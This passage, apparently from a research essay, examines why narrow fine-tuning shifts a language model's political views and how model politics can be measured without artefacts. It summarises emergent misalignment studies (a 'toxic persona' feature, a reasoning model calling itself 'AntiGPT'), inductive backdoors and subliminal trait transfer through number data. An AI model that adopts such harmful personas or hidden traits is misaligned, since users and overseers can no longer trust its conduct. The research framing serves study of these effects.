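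Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for the political results. Swapping the two prompts and the two features leaves the formula unchanged, so it predicts that training on opinions about crime should affect musical taste as much as an equal amount of training on music affects opinions about crime. This is easy to check, but not from Graham and colleagues' results, because they had no training set on criminal justice.

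The formula also simplifies greatly by treating training as a single step in a single layer. Fine-tuning changes many layers over many steps, and the model could learn to read a feature along a direction that avoids the overlap. The formula is best taken as a description of which way training first pushes the model.

### Learning to be a certain kind of person

During its original training, a model learns to continue text by many different people. According to the persona account, fine-tuning makes the model write more like the kind of person who would give the training answers, because this makes those answers more probable, which is what training rewards. That kind of person also has opinions on other subjects, and the model starts to express them.

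Many weak cues could together have a large effect. Suppose a model begins with equal odds that the speaker is conservative or liberal, and that each country-music answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from a conservative as from a liberal. One answer raises the probability of a conservative speaker from 50 to 55 per cent, ten raise it to 86 per cent, and a hundred make it almost certain. Real answers aren't independent evidence, particularly when another model wrote them all to fit one taste, and fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds. But the arithmetic may explain why 100 statements of taste moved GPT-4.1 so far, although a single mention of a latte should hardly matter.

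Training can evoke a character who isn't malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) taught a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

The best-known internal evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then fine-tuned separate versions of the model on correct and incorrect answers. Only the versions trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned.

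The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most effective was usually active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57 per cent. Versions fine-tuned on incorrect advice in mathematics, science, health and car maintenance scored between 56 and 71 per cent. Steering those versions away from the feature suppressed the misalignment.

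Some of the reasoning that models wrote before answering also fits this account. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or called itself "AntiGPT". The reward was only a score, so the model couldn't have copied these characters from example answers and must have learned them before this training.

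Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature that responded to requests for an "evil" assistant gave a misalignment rate of 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the features selected by meaning caused misalignment. But random features, which they tested in three of the models, had almost no effect, with average best rates of at most 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features.

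They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

A persona account can explain this difference, because an answer in the assistant's own voice is evidence of the assistant's character and a novel about a tyrant is not. The geometric account can also explain it. A page of fiction looks very different from a user's question, so the overlap between the training input and the test prompt, the first bracket in the formula, would be small. The documents and the answers also had different writers, and Vetter and colleagues say that phrasing typical of a model may have contributed.

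### Losing the default assistant

A model that adopts a new character may also lose its old one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice had to do with giving explanations and practical advice. The one that fell most was especially active at the start of the assistant's replies, and restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned versions of the model. OpenAI speculates that learning any new persona, even a harmless one, suppresses the default persona.

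Training on right-leaning economics may have weakened GPT-4.1's default assistant persona, and with it some of the model's usual caution. This could explain why its answers became more extreme on far-left prompts as well as far-right ones. The same mechanism could have affected the version trained on balanced economics. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4.1's activations, so the easiest way to check would be to inspect a version of Gemma with the same training.

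The persona account does not easily explain other results, such as the shift towards starboard. It also suggests that a few examples in a prompt should reveal the speaker's character, yet Graham and colleagues' five right-leaning examples had almost no average effect on other subjects. The model may have treated the examples as a style to imitate only when discussing economics.

A more general problem is that almost any pattern of answers fits some character we could imagine. The snobbish professor that Graham and colleagues propose would be stronger evidence if they had described the professor's views before testing the classical-music version.

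The internal evidence may also be less stable than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

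### Why the lesson doesn't stay narrow

A model could in theory learn to prefer country music and change nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of narrow learning for harmful advice. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' summary, the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. A more efficient solution fits the training answers equally well with a smaller change to the weights, and a more stable one keeps more of that fit when the weights are slightly disturbed.

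Intuitively, a model has to learn more to give bad advice only about medicine than to give bad advice about everything, because it must also learn to switch the behavior off on other subjects. If the training data contains only medical questions, nothing rewards the model for learning that switch. The same reasoning applies to a dataset that contains only music. It may also explain why adding 200 generic examples weakened the political shifts in GPT-4.1, since those examples rewarded the model for keeping its usual voice on other subjects.

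Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the training data better also gave more aligned answers elsewhere. On tests with at least 200 questions, the largest such difference was only about 4 points out of 100. They tried only one model and one dataset, and they note that all the runs may have reached the same solution.

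A model's existing knowledge also affects which solutions are easy for it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version. The researchers varied how much of the misaligned version a model saw in its original training, then fine-tuned it to misbehave on one task in one domain. On a hard task, more early exposure increased the spread to other domains, measured relative to the effect in the trained domain, from about 0.20 to 0.37. On an easy task, it made little difference.

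A stereotype common in the original training text could likewise be easier to bring out than a rare one. This would fit either explanation, because common associations should produce both closer features and more familiar characters.

### Owls hidden in numbers

A trait can pass from one model to another through data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent otherwise.

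A short calculation suggests how this is possible. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that made it like owls. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The inner product of this change with δ is

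η ‖*J*δ‖²

The training step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, even if the input is a list of numbers. This result depends on both models starting from the same weights. If they don't, the same change to the weights can have an entirely different effect on the student.

Token entanglement is a more specific proposal for how numbers could carry the trait. Because the vectors that a model uses to score tokens overlap, raising the score for "owl" may slightly raise the score for some unrelated number. A teacher model that favors owls would then write that number a little more often. Training a student model with the same overlaps to write the number would make it a little more likely to output "owl". The overlap is accidental, so another model might connect the same number with a different animal.

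In a companion summary to *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model. According to a Nature Asia press release, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear, and traits such as a favourite animal may be too simple to represent more complex ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. If so, the effect would occur in even fewer cases.

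Subliminal learning therefore can't explain most of the political shifts. Claude models wrote the music and economics answers that changed GPT-4.1, and GPT-4 wrote the answers that changed Llama 2. These teachers and students didn't share a base model. Think-tank text written by people also shifted GPT-4.1. The meaning of the political data was also relevant, so a student could learn from it without a hidden signal.

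The possibility matters more for a company that trains a model on another version's output. If a right-leaning version of a model wrote programming exercises to train its base model, the base model might shift right even if no exercise mentioned politics. Nobody reading the exercises could see the cause, and filtering them for political content wouldn't help.

### Overlap and persona as two levels of description

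The overlap and persona accounts are partly compatible. The toxic persona feature is a direction in activation space, so strengthening it should affect neighbouring features. Wang and colleagues found that the features for sarcasm and related traits pointed in more similar directions than random features did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest that personas may be a higher-level description of what happens that captures correlation more than mechanism.

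Much of the evidence fits both accounts. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different harmful subjects changes a model's weights in similar directions. This could be because each dataset evokes the same character, or because each strengthens features that are close to the same harmful features.

Examples in a prompt can also shift a model's answers on other subjects, and the formula for fine-tuning doesn't apply because the weights stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 16 narrow examples in a prompt produced broadly misaligned answers between 1 and 24 per cent of the time, depending on the model and subject. As few as two examples could have some effect. Overlap could still matter, since the examples activate features that interfere with others. The researchers favour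 a third explanation, a conflict between following the examples and staying safe. Telling models to put safety first reduced the effect.

The accounts differ on how training on country music leads to harsher views on crime. If overlap is the direct cause, strengthening the music feature is enough to shift those views, no matter who likes the music. In the persona account, the views shift only if the preference is evidence about the speaker.

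A researcher could test direct overlap against the persona account by training two versions of a model on the same songs and the same reasons for liking them. In one version, the assistant would recommend the songs as its own favourites. In the other, it would answer on a neighbour's behalf when users asked what the neighbour might enjoy. Direct overlap predicts that both versions shift right on criminal justice by similar amounts. The persona account predicts that the first shifts much further, because the second version's answers reveal the neighbour's taste rather than the assistant's. The researcher would have to check that training strengthened the country-music feature equally in both versions, since a model may represent its own tastes differently from other people's.

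## When the correlation is a product of the measurement

Overlapping features and inferred personas are both explanations of a correlation, so a researcher first has to establish that the correlation exists. This is difficult because a model's measured politics depend heavily on the method used to measure them.

### Balanced essays and forced votes

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write about 107 Swedish political issues, such as whether to tax meat or leave NATO. They combined each issue with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, for and against), for a total of 148,302 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how far each text supported the proposal.

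With neutral framing, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the issues, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50. Grok was to the right of the others on migration, crime and gender, but overall it was about as close to the centre-left Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another, which is why Chalmers University of Technology titled its press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

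In October, a research studio called Convovo published a test in which GPT and Grok looked strongly partisan. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the researchers asked both models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT named the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok named the Republican in 92 per cent.

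| | Swedish study | American study |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | GPT Chat Latest (May 2026), Grok 4.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 |
| Task | Write a text about a policy | Name a candidate, using web search |
| Score | Average support for each proposal | Share of picks for each party |
| Refusals | GPT 0.2%, Grok 0.7% | GPT 22%, Grok 26% |

The studies differ in country, model version and task, and nobody can say how much each contributes. But the scoring alone would make the results differ. If a model always names whichever candidate it rates slightly higher, a tiny but consistent preference for Democrats produces nearly 100 per cent Democratic picks. The Swedish scoring instead moves a model that writes balanced texts towards the middle. Bruinsma and colleagues scored a balanced text as 0 and coded every party's position as ±1 or ±2, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between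 1 and 2 points from every party. GPT's distances from the eight parties ranged from 1.52 to 1.78, so its place in the middle partly reflects how it writes essays.

Web search also affected the answers. In the published data, 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, found that Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races when Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names. GPT still picked Democrats in 24 of a first sample of 30 such races. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights and that Grok's comes from what it searches for. But the test removed search and added the names at the same time, and every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove.

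Even the ranking of models from left to right can change. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. A researcher who correlates Grok's politics with its holiday advice therefore has to measure both in the same version, with the same settings.

### Repeating a question and rewording it

Models usually give the same answer when asked exactly the same question again. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put bills, court cases and survey questions to 43 models. Median agreement between repeated runs was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

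Changing how the question is asked is a harder test. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues in five ways, and the stance held in only 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Translating the question had the largest effect, and models tended to side with the country whose language was used. One of the five ways gave the model an argument for the other side, so some of the changes in stance are reasonable responses rather than measurement errors.

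A researcher can deal with this by averaging over many versions of the questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations each, varying things such as language, instructions and answer format, and reported the spread as well as the average. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) instead tested a model on each politician's post with five multiple-choice questions and two writing tasks, and discarded the case if the model supported the post in one format and opposed it in another. This gives cleaner data but favours subjects on which models have firm positions, and those may not be the subjects that correlate with taste.

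An average score can also hide differences between topics. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate overall scores often took strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. If holiday choices correlate with views on immigration but not on taxes, a single left–right score will make that correlation harder to detect.

Random instability mostly hides correlations. The observed correlation is roughly

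true correlation × √(reliability of the political score × reliability of the choice)

where reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3. False correlations come from chance and from anything that distorts both measurements in the same direction.

### Ten correlations from nothing

Suppose a researcher measures the politics of 24 models and correlates the scores with 200 choices that have nothing to do with politics. The usual test converts each correlation *r* among *n* models into

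*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 24 models, *t* must be above 2.07 or below −2.07 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, which means that *r* must be above about 0.40 or below about −0.40. Chance alone produces a correlation that large 5 per cent of the time, so about 10 of the 200 choices will appear significant even if none is related to political stance. A paper that reported only those ten, with a plausible explanation for each, would then be wrong about all of them.

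The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 correlations then has to reach the 0.025 per cent level, which requires an *r* of about 0.68. Holm's method, which Bruinsma and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Bruinsma and colleagues compared 28 pairs of parties for each model, and no difference remained significant after the correction.

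These corrections make real effects easy to miss. With 24 models, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach the threshold of 0.68 only about one time in ten. A researcher can miss fewer real effects by using one group of models to find promising choices and a second group to test them. If ten choices remain to be tested, the threshold in a new group of 24 models falls to about 0.55.

The 200 choices will also correlate with one another, since a model that recommends a beach may be more likely to recommend sandals. False positives then come in clumps, so one survey might produce none and another thirty. Researchers can shuffle the political scores among the models many times and count the "significant" correlations each time to see how large these clumps can get by chance.

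### Twenty-four models from eight companies

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. The reasoning above depends on those models being independent, but they came from only eight companies.

Suppose each company contributes three models that answer identically. The sample then contains only eight independent cases, and a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. A researcher who kept the threshold of 0.40 would find about 64 false correlations among the 200 choices instead of 10. Real models from one company don't answer identically, so the number would probably be between 10 and 64.

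Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that xAI probably trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. It also reports that Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the 107 issues, so any correlation across the six models would depend largely on what Grok and GPT happened to choose.

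One check is to average the models from each company, then recalculate the correlation with each company left out in turn. If the correlation disappears without xAI, it depends on Grok and doesn't hold for language models in general. A permutation test should likewise keep each company's models together when shuffling.

A better design compares left-trained and right-trained versions of the same base model, so that whatever they both inherited cancels out. If politics had no effect, the differences across eight unrelated base models would all point the same way less than 1 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning data should vary too, because a quirk in one dataset could push all eight differences in the same direction.

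### Option order and agreement

If a political questionnaire always lists the left-wing answer first, and a set of travel questions always lists the beach first, a model that picks the first option 70 per cent of the time regardless of content will look both left-wing and fond of beaches. A model that picks it half the time will look neutral on both. Across models that differ in how often they pick the first option, the political and travel scores will correlate, although neither score measures a preference about politics or travel. A preference for the letter A would have the same effect if those answers were always labelled A.

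Researchers can control for this by asking every question with the options in every order and with the letters swapped. Debevc and colleagues note that random guessing, always picking the first option and favouring one answer token then all average out to the centre. Researchers should still report the results for each order, because a 50–50 split can come from a model that has no preference or from one that always picks the first option.

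Shuffling the options doesn't remove a model's tendency to agree. If "agree" is the left-wing answer to most political items, and the taste items ask whether the model agrees that beaches are relaxing, a model that tends to agree will score high on both. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used free-text answers as a check for this reason, but free text may not remove the tendency either. In the Swedish study, the five models other than Grok on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are hard to reconcile. Some of the "neutral" tasks were to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt a policy, which invites agreement.

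The remedy is to ask each question in both directions. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tried to shift models left or right with example answers, then tested them on yes–no questions in which "Yes" favoured personal or economic freedom. When they reversed the questions, most of the models shifted in the opposite direction from what was expected, so the shift wasn't a change of political view. The researchers suspect the models had seen similar tests in training. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how readily the models said "Yes".

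### Answers that never arrive

The percentages in the American study leave out refusals. GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,437 answers (75 per cent of the total), and Grok named a Republican in 952 (66 per cent). Refusal rates also vary widely between models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer questions in two political quizzes.

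Refusals can create a correlation if they aren't random. Suppose a company trains its model to decline questions about abortion and immigration, where it would have leaned left, but not questions about taxes, where it leans right. The model's political score moves right even though its views haven't changed. If the same cautious training makes it recommend safe, familiar resorts, conservatism will seem to be linked to choosing those resorts.

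In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first model whether a language model answers, then model the political lean of the answers it gives. In their tests, on models that are now old, the unmodified versions often avoided questions more than they took sides. They also warn that a "neutral" option cannot replace a refusal option, because choosing "neutral" can mean either a moderate view or an unwillingness to say.

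A good analysis reports refusals separately and compares models only on questions that all of them answered. It also recalculates the correlation with every refusal counted as left-wing, then with every refusal counted as right-wing. If the sign changes, the data can't establish the direction of the correlation. Answers can also be missing for reasons other than refusal. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank texts, nearly all after reaching a length limit.

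### A judge with its own lean

When a language model scores free-text answers, its random mistakes only weaken a correlation, but a bias that matches the stereotype being tested can create one. If the scoring model rates a recommendation of Tulsa as conservative, conservative models will appear to give conservative travel advice, because the same association affects both the political score and the travel score.

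Existing checks mostly measure overall accuracy. In Alali and colleagues' study, human reviewers accepted 58 of 60 labels, although the judge was also one of the nine models tested. Osman and colleagues' judge was right on 31 of 35 replies to politicians and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. With so few cases, a score of 28 out of 35 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64 to 90 per cent. Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 texts for human coders, who haven't finished checking them.

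The judge's overall accuracy matters less here than whether it makes different mistakes for left-leaning and right-leaning models. Human coders should check samples from both without knowing which is which. The coders should come from both parties, because they have political leans of their own. In the study Stanford describes, Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven.

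Giving the judge less to interpret is safer still. One judge can score the political answers while a second, which never sees them, records only which city the model named. Replacing the second judge with a program that searches for city names would avoid any bias a judge might have about a city such as Tulsa.

### Models that simply say what they think

Some models state preferences readily and others hedge, and this difference alone can make their answers on any two subjects correlate. Suppose three models have the same tastes. When they state a political preference, it is left-wing 80 per cent of the time, and when they state a preference between the beach and the mountains, it is for the beach 70 per cent of the time. They differ only in how often they state a preference, and the researcher scores a hedged answer as zero.

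| Questions on which the model commits itself | Left minus right | Beach minus mountains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 |
| 90% | 54 | 36 |

The last two columns correlate perfectly, even though no model states views further left than another's. Differences between real models may be smaller, but they exist. In the Swedish study, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 issues, and Grok did so on only 9.

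To control for a model's readiness to state a preference, a researcher can measure it separately with trivial questions, such as whether jigsaws are better than crosswords, and compare models that state preferences equally often. It also helps to calculate a model's lean from its stated preferences alone, as long as the researcher reports the hedged answers too.

In fine-tuning experiments, the control version should learn to be as opinionated as the politically trained versions but without a consistent lean, for example from a mixture of firm left-wing and firm right-wing answers. Graham and colleagues trained their balanced version to present both sides, which teaches it to hedge. Their comparison of left-trained and right-trained versions is more convincing because both learned to take sides.

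### When damage looks like moderation

When fine-tuning damages a model, its answers become more erratic, which pulls its scores towards the middle. If the original model was strongly left-wing and strongly preferred cities to the countryside, the damaged version will seem more right-wing and more favourable to the countryside.

If half of GPT-4.1's answers to the Political Compass Test became random, its economic score would move from −8.4 to about −4.2. That is close to what Graham and colleagues found after training the model on either balanced or right-leaning economics. Their mathematics test makes it unlikely that training damaged the model this much, but the political score alone couldn't rule that out.

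Random answers can't explain a large move past the centre. Under Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the test's scoring, a model that answered at random would typically score within about 2 points of zero on the economic scale and 1.2 points on the social scale. The country-music version scored +6.1 on the social scale, about five times that 1.2-point distance.

Asking a model to explain its ratings, as Terry did, can expose incoherence that the ratings alone don't show. Asking the same question in several wordings and counting how often the answer reverses would do this systematically. A good control is a version of the model given the same amount of training in the same format, but with the answers shuffled among the questions or drawn from an apolitical subject. If it shifts as much as the political versions do, the political content of their training didn't cause the shift.

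### Choices that are political after all

Finally, the correlation may be real but unsurprising, because the choice has a political meaning that the researcher missed. Bruinsma and colleagues' list of Swedish issues includes whether to hunt more wolves and whether state museums should be free. A foreigner could easily mistake the question about wolves for a neutral one about nature. Political meanings also change. Debevc and colleagues point out that the Political Compass Test dates from 2001 and that some of its questions may no longer divide people as they did then.

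Before the experiment, the researcher should ask people from the relevant culture to rate how political each choice seems, without telling them the expected result. The model can rate the choices too, since its training data may contain associations that the raters don't know. If the correlations appear only among choices that the people or the model rated as political, the model has learned ordinary cultural knowledge. Asking in another language about places with no American associations is another check.

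Invented options allow a stricter test. A researcher could ask right-trained and left-trained versions of a model to choose between two made-up towns with identical descriptions, swapping the names and the order. Neither version should have a consistent preference. The researcher could then make one town cheaper, or give it a music scene, and see which detail makes the two versions choose differently again.

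## How to test whether a shared representation causes the correlation

Suppose a team fine-tunes two versions of an open-weight model, one on right-leaning economics answers and the other on left-leaning ones. The right-trained version then recommends road trips over city breaks more often than the left-trained version. This model and all its numbers are invented to show how a full test could run. The published results discussed alongside it carry their authors' names.

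The invented team has already swapped the order of the options, reworded the questions and counted refusals, and the difference is still there. The right-trained version chooses the road trip 62 per cent of the time and the left-trained version 44 per cent. To make shifts comparable at every starting level, the team converts both figures to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(chance of road trip / chance of city break)

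This gives 0.49 for the right-trained version and −0.24 for the left-trained one, a gap of 0.73. The test has to measure how much of this gap comes from overlap between the model's features for politics and for holidays.

The candidate explanations predict different results at each step. The last column covers both a general loosening of the model's answers and measurement errors.

| Step | Overlapping features | Inferred person | Link between words | Drift or measurement |
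|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two directions | Closer than most pairs | Close or not | Close only if the texts share words | No closer than most pairs |
| Steer politics to the right | More road trips, in proportion to the overlap | More road trips, if conservatives supposedly like them | Effect depends on the wording | No more effect than other directions |
| Steer towards road trips | Politics moves right | Politics moves only if the direction expresses a speaker's taste | Effect depends on the wording | No more effect than other directions |
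| Ablate the political direction | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks for some wordings | Gap stays |
| State the speaker's politics, then steer | Road trips still increase | Little further change | Effect depends on the wording | No more effect than other directions |
| Retrain to break the tie | Gap and overlap both shrink | Gap shrinks, overlap may stay | Gap shrinks for the trained wordings | Same as after any extra training |

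### Two directions from separate texts

The team builds the political direction from 500 pairs of short left-leaning and right-leaning policy statements, matched in subject, length and tone. It subtracts the left-leaning statement's activation from the right-leaning one's in each pair, then averages the differences. The holiday direction comes from 500 other pairs, in which one text describes a road trip and the other a city break. The team uses separate texts because a group of writers might share both political views and holiday habits, and their style could then appear in both directions.

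The holiday texts contain no political parties, policies, place names, pickup trucks or churches. The team checks this with a word list and human readers. It should not filter the texts with the model's own political probe. If the model represents road trips as slightly conservative, the probe would flag the most typical road-trip texts, and deleting them would remove the association the team wants to measure.

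The choice of layer also matters. Tam steered at layer 18 of 32 because a change at the last layer would leave no later computation to carry its effects. Hu and colleagues found that changes at very early or very late layers badly distorted the activations or hardly affected them. The invented team chooses a middle layer and repeats the main steps at two others.

A probe trained to recognise right-leaning statements may instead have learned to recognise something that often accompanies them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example that if French texts are mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to detect men. Matched pairs reduce this problem, and the team also tests its probes on texts in which the usual associations fail, such as a left-wing speech by someone who loves long drives. In their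 study of truth and morality, Kozlowski and colleagues took the further precaution of building one set of classifiers from hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "mistaken".

### Is the overlap unusual?

The cosine between the invented team's two directions is 0.24. The team compares this with the cosines between random pairs of 1,000 other directions, built in the same way from contrasts such as wet and dry or wooden and metal. Random vectors would make the overlap look more unusual than it is, because activations from real text bunch together. Ignoring the sign, 97 per cent of the pairs have a cosine below 0.24. The overlap is unusual, but a team that compared politics with 200 kinds of everyday choice would expect about six to overlap at least this much by chance.

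A third property may produce the overlap. Road trips usually go through the countryside, and rural Americans are more conservative. The team builds a rural–urban axis and finds that it has a cosine of 0.30 with the political direction and 0.55 with the holiday direction. This axis contributes 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 to the overlap, or about two thirds of the total. After the team removes it from both directions, their cosine falls to 0.09. The original overlap therefore came mainly from the rural–urban component that both directions share.

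Removing a shared direction can also remove information about the variables being compared. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* reports an example involving the planes in which a model represents two timers. Removing the most closely aligned direction raised the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees. But that direction alone gave nearly half of the above-chance accuracy in reading one of the timers, so it was more than background noise.

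### The cosine depends on the coordinates

The directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.5. If someone doubles the second entry of every activation and halves the weights that the next layer applies to it, the outputs stay the same, but the second direction becomes (0.5, 1.73) and the cosine falls to 0.28. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made changes of this kind to two small image classifiers. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosines between hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 in one classifier and 0.05 in the other.

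How serious this is depends on where in the model a researcher measures. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), an attention block leaves free in this way the coordinates of its queries and keys, the vectors it compares to decide which earlier tokens to use. Angles between these vectors therefore have no fixed meaning. That freedom doesn't affect the hidden states passed between layers, which the invented team uses, but a few directions along which activations vary greatly can still dominate every cosine there.

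Park and colleagues proposed measuring overlap in a way that reflects what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change while the other stays the same. Language and sex are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A causal inner product is one that gives zero for every pair of separable concepts. Under some assumptions, a researcher can estimate one from the vectors that the model uses to score tokens:

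⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *v*

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of those vectors across the vocabulary, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested had directions nearly perpendicular to one another. Steering along the male–female direction, adjusted in the same way, raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the score of "King" relative to "king".

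The causal inner product is useful for steering with fewer side effects, but it is a poor test of whether a model connects politics with holidays. A conservative can take a city break, so the two concepts are separable, and an exact causal inner product would be zero whatever the model had learned. An estimated one can still differ from zero. *When Language Representations Interact* treats values near zero as a sign of separability and consistent departures from zero as leftover associations.

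*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same transformation makes joy and sadness nearly perpendicular, although they are opposites. It has the same effect on nonsense categories made of random objects, and even on concepts in a model with untrained weights. In high dimensions, the transformation makes almost everything nearly perpendicular, so a value near zero is weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

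Park and colleagues' formula also uses the output vectors, not the middle layers. For the middle layers, a researcher can use the covariance of the hidden states. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* computed this covariance at each layer from 600 prompts and added a small constant so that the matrix could be inverted. The adjusted cosine between the study's two directions was 0.47 at the first layer and −0.23 near the end. But 600 prompts can show variation along at most 600 directions, and large models have thousands. The added constant determines the result along all the others, so a careful team would use many more prompts and try several constants.

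*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* compares associations between word groups before and after whitening, and classifies each as stable, disappearing or emerging. The invented team could do the same with its 200 everyday choices and give the most weight to the stable associations.

There is also a measure of overlap that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers. When a change of coordinates doubles an entry of a steering vector, it halves the matching entry of a probe, so the inner product of the two stays the same. The team therefore trains a holiday probe *w* and calculates

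overlap ratio = (*w* · *p*) / (*w* · *v*)

where *p* is the average difference between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, and *v* is the average difference between road-trip and city-break texts. The result is 0.22. Going from a typical left-leaning statement to a typical right-leaning one raises the model's "road trip" reading by 22 per cent as much as going from a city-break text to a road-trip text.

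### Steering in both directions

High alignment alone doesn't show that the model uses the overlap, so the team has to change one concept and measure the effect on the other. It first adds *v* to the original model's activations and finds that the log-odds of choosing the road trip rise by 2.0. If the overlap alone connects the two subjects, adding *p* should raise those log-odds by about 0.22 × 2.0 = 0.44. The team writes this prediction down before steering along *p* so that it doesn't count a shift of any size as a success.

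Like Kozlowski and Boutyline, the team adds the vector only to the tokens that name the things being judged, here the two holidays. It steers the model both left and right, reverses the sign of the leftward result and averages the two. It also sums the probabilities of the capitalised and uncapitalised forms of each answer, as Kozlowski and colleagues did.

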